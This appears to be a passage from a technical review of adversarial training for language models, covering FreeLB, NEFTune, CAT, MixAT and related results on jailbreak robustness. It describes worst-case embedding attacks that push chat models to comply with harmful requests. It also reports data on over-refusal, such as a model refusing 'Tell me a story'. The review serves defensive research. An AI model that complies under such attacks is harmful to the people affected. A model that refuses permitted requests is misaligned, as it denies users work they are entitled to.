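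Researchers usually perturb the numbers that a language model computes from the text. The model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can change those numbers within a budget. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead perturbed the activations of several later layers, each with its own ℓ2 budget. The perturbed numbers usually don't correspond to any real text, so a model's resistance to them is only indirect evidence that it resists changes in wording.

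### Adversarial training that raised test scores

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) designed *FreeLB* to improve accuracy, not security. For each batch, the method starts from a small random perturbation of the embeddings and takes a few PGD steps. It computes the gradient for the weights at every step, then updates the weights once with the average of these gradients. The model therefore trains on the weaker perturbations from earlier steps as well as the stronger ones from later steps.

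Zhu and colleagues took two language models that had already learned from large amounts of text and used worst-case perturbations while training them further on particular tasks (fine-tuning). The overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. They contrasted these gains with the drops in accuracy on images.

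RoBERTa-large's largest gain was 3.1 points, on CoLA, which has 8,500 training sentences. It gained only 0.4 points on two tasks with more than 360,000 examples each. This pattern suggests that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, although the gain on MRPC, which has 3,700 examples, was only 0.5 points. Plain PGD raised scores on two of three small tasks and slightly lowered the score on the third, so the benefit does not depend entirely on averaging over the steps.

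Zhu and colleagues attributed the accuracy gains from adversarial training in language models to invariance, since a model whose predictions change little around each input should do better on new inputs. This doesn't explain why image classifiers differ, because adversarial training also makes them more invariant but lowers their accuracy.

The small size of the perturbations is a more likely explanation than pretraining for why language models avoid the drop in clean accuracy, since pretraining did not prevent that drop in vision transformers. Zhu and colleagues searched for the worst perturbation within roughly the training budget, using examples that all their models classified correctly. The perturbations they found raised the ordinary RoBERTa's loss by a median of only 0.0005 on one task, 0.0006 on another and 0.01 on a third. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, fail on nearly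 every attacked image. The language models had little vulnerability to remove at these budgets, so they may have had few useful features to give up.

FreeLB is still in use, but a method that needs less computation can match it. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, reports a score of 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a simple penalty on inconsistent predictions. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model, because FreeLB required extra computation.

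### Random noise during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers requests, by fine-tuning it on example requests and answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings at this stage. They drew a number between −1 and 1 for every embedding value and multiplied it by

α/√(Ld)

where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of values per token and α sets the strength. The noise then has an ℓ2 length of about α/√3 however long the text is. With α = 5, 100 tokens and 4,096 values per token, no value moves by more than 0.008. In a sample of 5,200 training texts, noise of the strengths they used never moved an embedding closer to a different token.

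AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older model. LLaMA-2-7B reportedly won 29.8% of these comparisons when tuned on the Alpaca dataset without noise and 64.7% when tuned on it with noise. Adding noise while tuning on three other datasets raised the win rate by 8 to 9 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

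The measured benefit depends on the judge. The gain on Alpaca was 35 points when GPT-4 judged the answers, but 14 when ChatGPT did. When the researchers compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, they preferred the noise-trained model in 75% of the pairs that were not ties, while GPT-4 preferred it in 93%.

The noise-trained models also wrote much longer answers, and judges tend to favour those. Jain and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-1 tuned on Alpaca:

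| Model | Average length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 375 | 32.4% |
| The same, asked for long and comprehensive answers | 621 | 48.0% |
| The same, prevented from stopping early | 1,111 | 38.6% |
| Tuning with noise | 1,058 | 62.0% |

Asking for longer answers, without any noise, recovered about half of the gain, so length does not seem to explain all of it. Jain and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from copying the style and wording of a small dataset. Their noise-trained model had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on another dataset, as one would expect from a regulariser. *SymNoise* (2023), a variant that uses opposing pairs of noise, reached 69.0% in the Alpaca comparison, and its answers were slightly longer still.

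Much of the gain from noise disappeared with better data and stronger models. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tuned three models on 1,000 carefully improved examples and tested them on a harder version of AlpacaEval, which compares their answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. Noise raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B from 6.0% to 7.9%, but it added only 0.2 points for Mistral-7B and 0.3 for Llama-2-13B. It slightly lowered Llama-2-13B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test also graded by a language model. Noise barely changed the length of the answers, and letting the models write longer ones did not raise their win rates, so length does not explain the remaining gain.

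Jain and colleagues also compared random noise directly with FreeLB, on LLaMA-1-7B with ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.3% after ordinary tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with random noise. FreeLB's worst-case perturbations raised the win rate, but by less than random noise did.

### Training chat models to refuse under attack

Makers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for inputs that make the models comply anyway. Adversarial training against these attacks uses larger perturbations than FreeLB does and has a clear drawback.

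Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced CAT, which perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests. Leaving out the weights on each term, its loss is

log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) − log p(good answer | u)

Here x is a harmful request, u is an ordinary one, and δ is the perturbation within the budget that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first two terms make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The third preserves ordinary behaviour. CAT needed about 700 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searched over actual tokens.

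Without the third term, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. They also capped the other two terms, because models trained to keep lowering them stopped answering harmless requests. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues replaced the third term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' predictions on ordinary conversations. This keeps the probability of every possible next token close to its original value, not just the probability of one good answer.

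Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, compared several kinds of training. One used randomly chosen rewordings of harmful requests. It is the nearest counterpart to noise augmentation, because it involves no search for the worst case, but the match is loose because the rewordings were already designed to mislead a model. CAT used worst-case embeddings, and MixAT applied worst-case perturbations to the rewordings as well. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that tend to draw refusals:

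| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 100) | XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests on which any attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 60.8% | 73.3 | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Random rewordings | 60.2% | 58.6 | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CAT | 58.0% | 65.7 | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| MixAT | 59.1% | 55.6 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 81.1% | 85.4 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Random rewordings | 80.8% | 71.6 | 92.0% | 100% |
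| CAT | 79.7% | 72.4 | 42.0% | 82.5% |
| MixAT | 80.7% | 70.3 | 47.2% | 7.5% |

As with images, training on random changes gave little protection and reduced performance modestly, while training on worst-case changes reduced it much more. But in language models the loss appeared mostly in the share of harmless requests answered, which fell by about half with CAT and MixAT, while MMLU fell by less than three points in every case. MT-Bench scores fell by 14 to 15 points even with random rewordings, so that loss doesn't require worst-case perturbations. The last column is based on only 40 harmful requests.

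Hu and colleagues also found, in 2026, that CAT left Llama3-8B's MMLU score almost unchanged, going from 63.8% to 63.7%, but lowered the share of XSTest requests answered from 66.0% to 46.4%. (The two teams evidently scored XSTest differently, since they started from the same model.) Hu and colleagues' own method trains on a wide range of generated harmful requests. It lowered the XSTest share to 53.6% without embedding perturbations and to 46.4% with them. More than half of the increase in refusals therefore came from learning to refuse, without any worst-case search. A larger weight on the term that preserves ordinary behaviour kept compliance close to the original level, with about as much robustness as earlier methods, so this weight works much like β in TRADES.

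Stable MMLU scores can hide refusals, because testers usually present the questions without the formatting that marks a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues added that formatting to 5,700 MMLU questions. The original Zephyr-7B chat model refused none of them, the CAT version refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308. The R2D2 version scored slightly higher on MMLU than ordinary Zephyr but answered only 17 of 40 harmless commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful requests in its training were also commands.

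It is also unclear how much of the small MMLU loss comes from the perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini with a related method that needs no ordinary examples, and it lost 2.2 points on MMLU with the perturbations and 4.1 without them. Robustness depended on the perturbations, since the models trained without them were about as easy to attack as before.

Stronger perturbations can reduce general ability, however. *SecPO* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. Doubling the number of attack steps on the embeddings from five to ten lowered the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45.2% to 25.9%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 69.7%. Training on a fixed set of attack texts gave a lower attack success rate of 1.8%. By contrast, *AdvChain*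 (2025), which trains reasoning models on misleading chains of reasoning without perturbing embeddings, reports changes of at most two points on mathematics and coding tests.

### Refusal without the loss of a feature

Hu and colleagues point out that a chat model has to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, whereas an image classifier has to keep one fixed label under perturbation. Only harmful requests need protection, and the training loss leaves ordinary requests unperturbed. This probably explains why the MMLU score falls so little. Perturbation budgets for language models are also harder to compare with those for images, and Hu and colleagues limit only the number of attack steps, not the size of the perturbation.

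Refusing more harmless requests need not mean that the model has lost a useful feature. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score with a standard deviation of 1 and refuses above a threshold. In this made-up example, an attack can lower a harmful request's score by 1:

| Requests | Average score | Refused above 3 | Refused above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding | 2 | 16% | 50% |
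| Harmful, under attack | 3 | 50% | 84% |
| Harmful | 4 | 84% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold makes the model more robust and triples its refusals of harmful-sounding requests, but the score contains as much information as before, so raising the threshold again would restore every answer. A classifier that has stopped using a non-robust feature cannot recover its accuracy by changing a threshold.

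Several results fit this account. Over-refusal occurs without worst-case perturbations, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports more of it after plain refusal training than after adversarial training (39.5% versus 28.5% for Llama3-8B, and 51.0% versus 17.5% for Llama2-7B). *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that wrongly refused requests tend to lie near the model's internal boundary between harmless and harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmless and one harmful, sharply reduced false refusals, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high.

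Training on such examples can also make a test misleading. Circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, seemed to avoid over-refusal, but its training data included the XSTest requests. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that when those requests were left out of training, compliance on XSTest fell slightly for a Llama model and drastically for a Mistral one.

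A shifted threshold is only part of the explanation. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that adversarial training moved the model's internal representations of harmless requests that sound harmful closer to those of harmful requests, so the scores had changed too. A calibration step after training reduced the resulting refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. If the models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. The correlation between these two rates was −0.03, so the models probably also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, although a sample of 21 could miss a moderate correlation.
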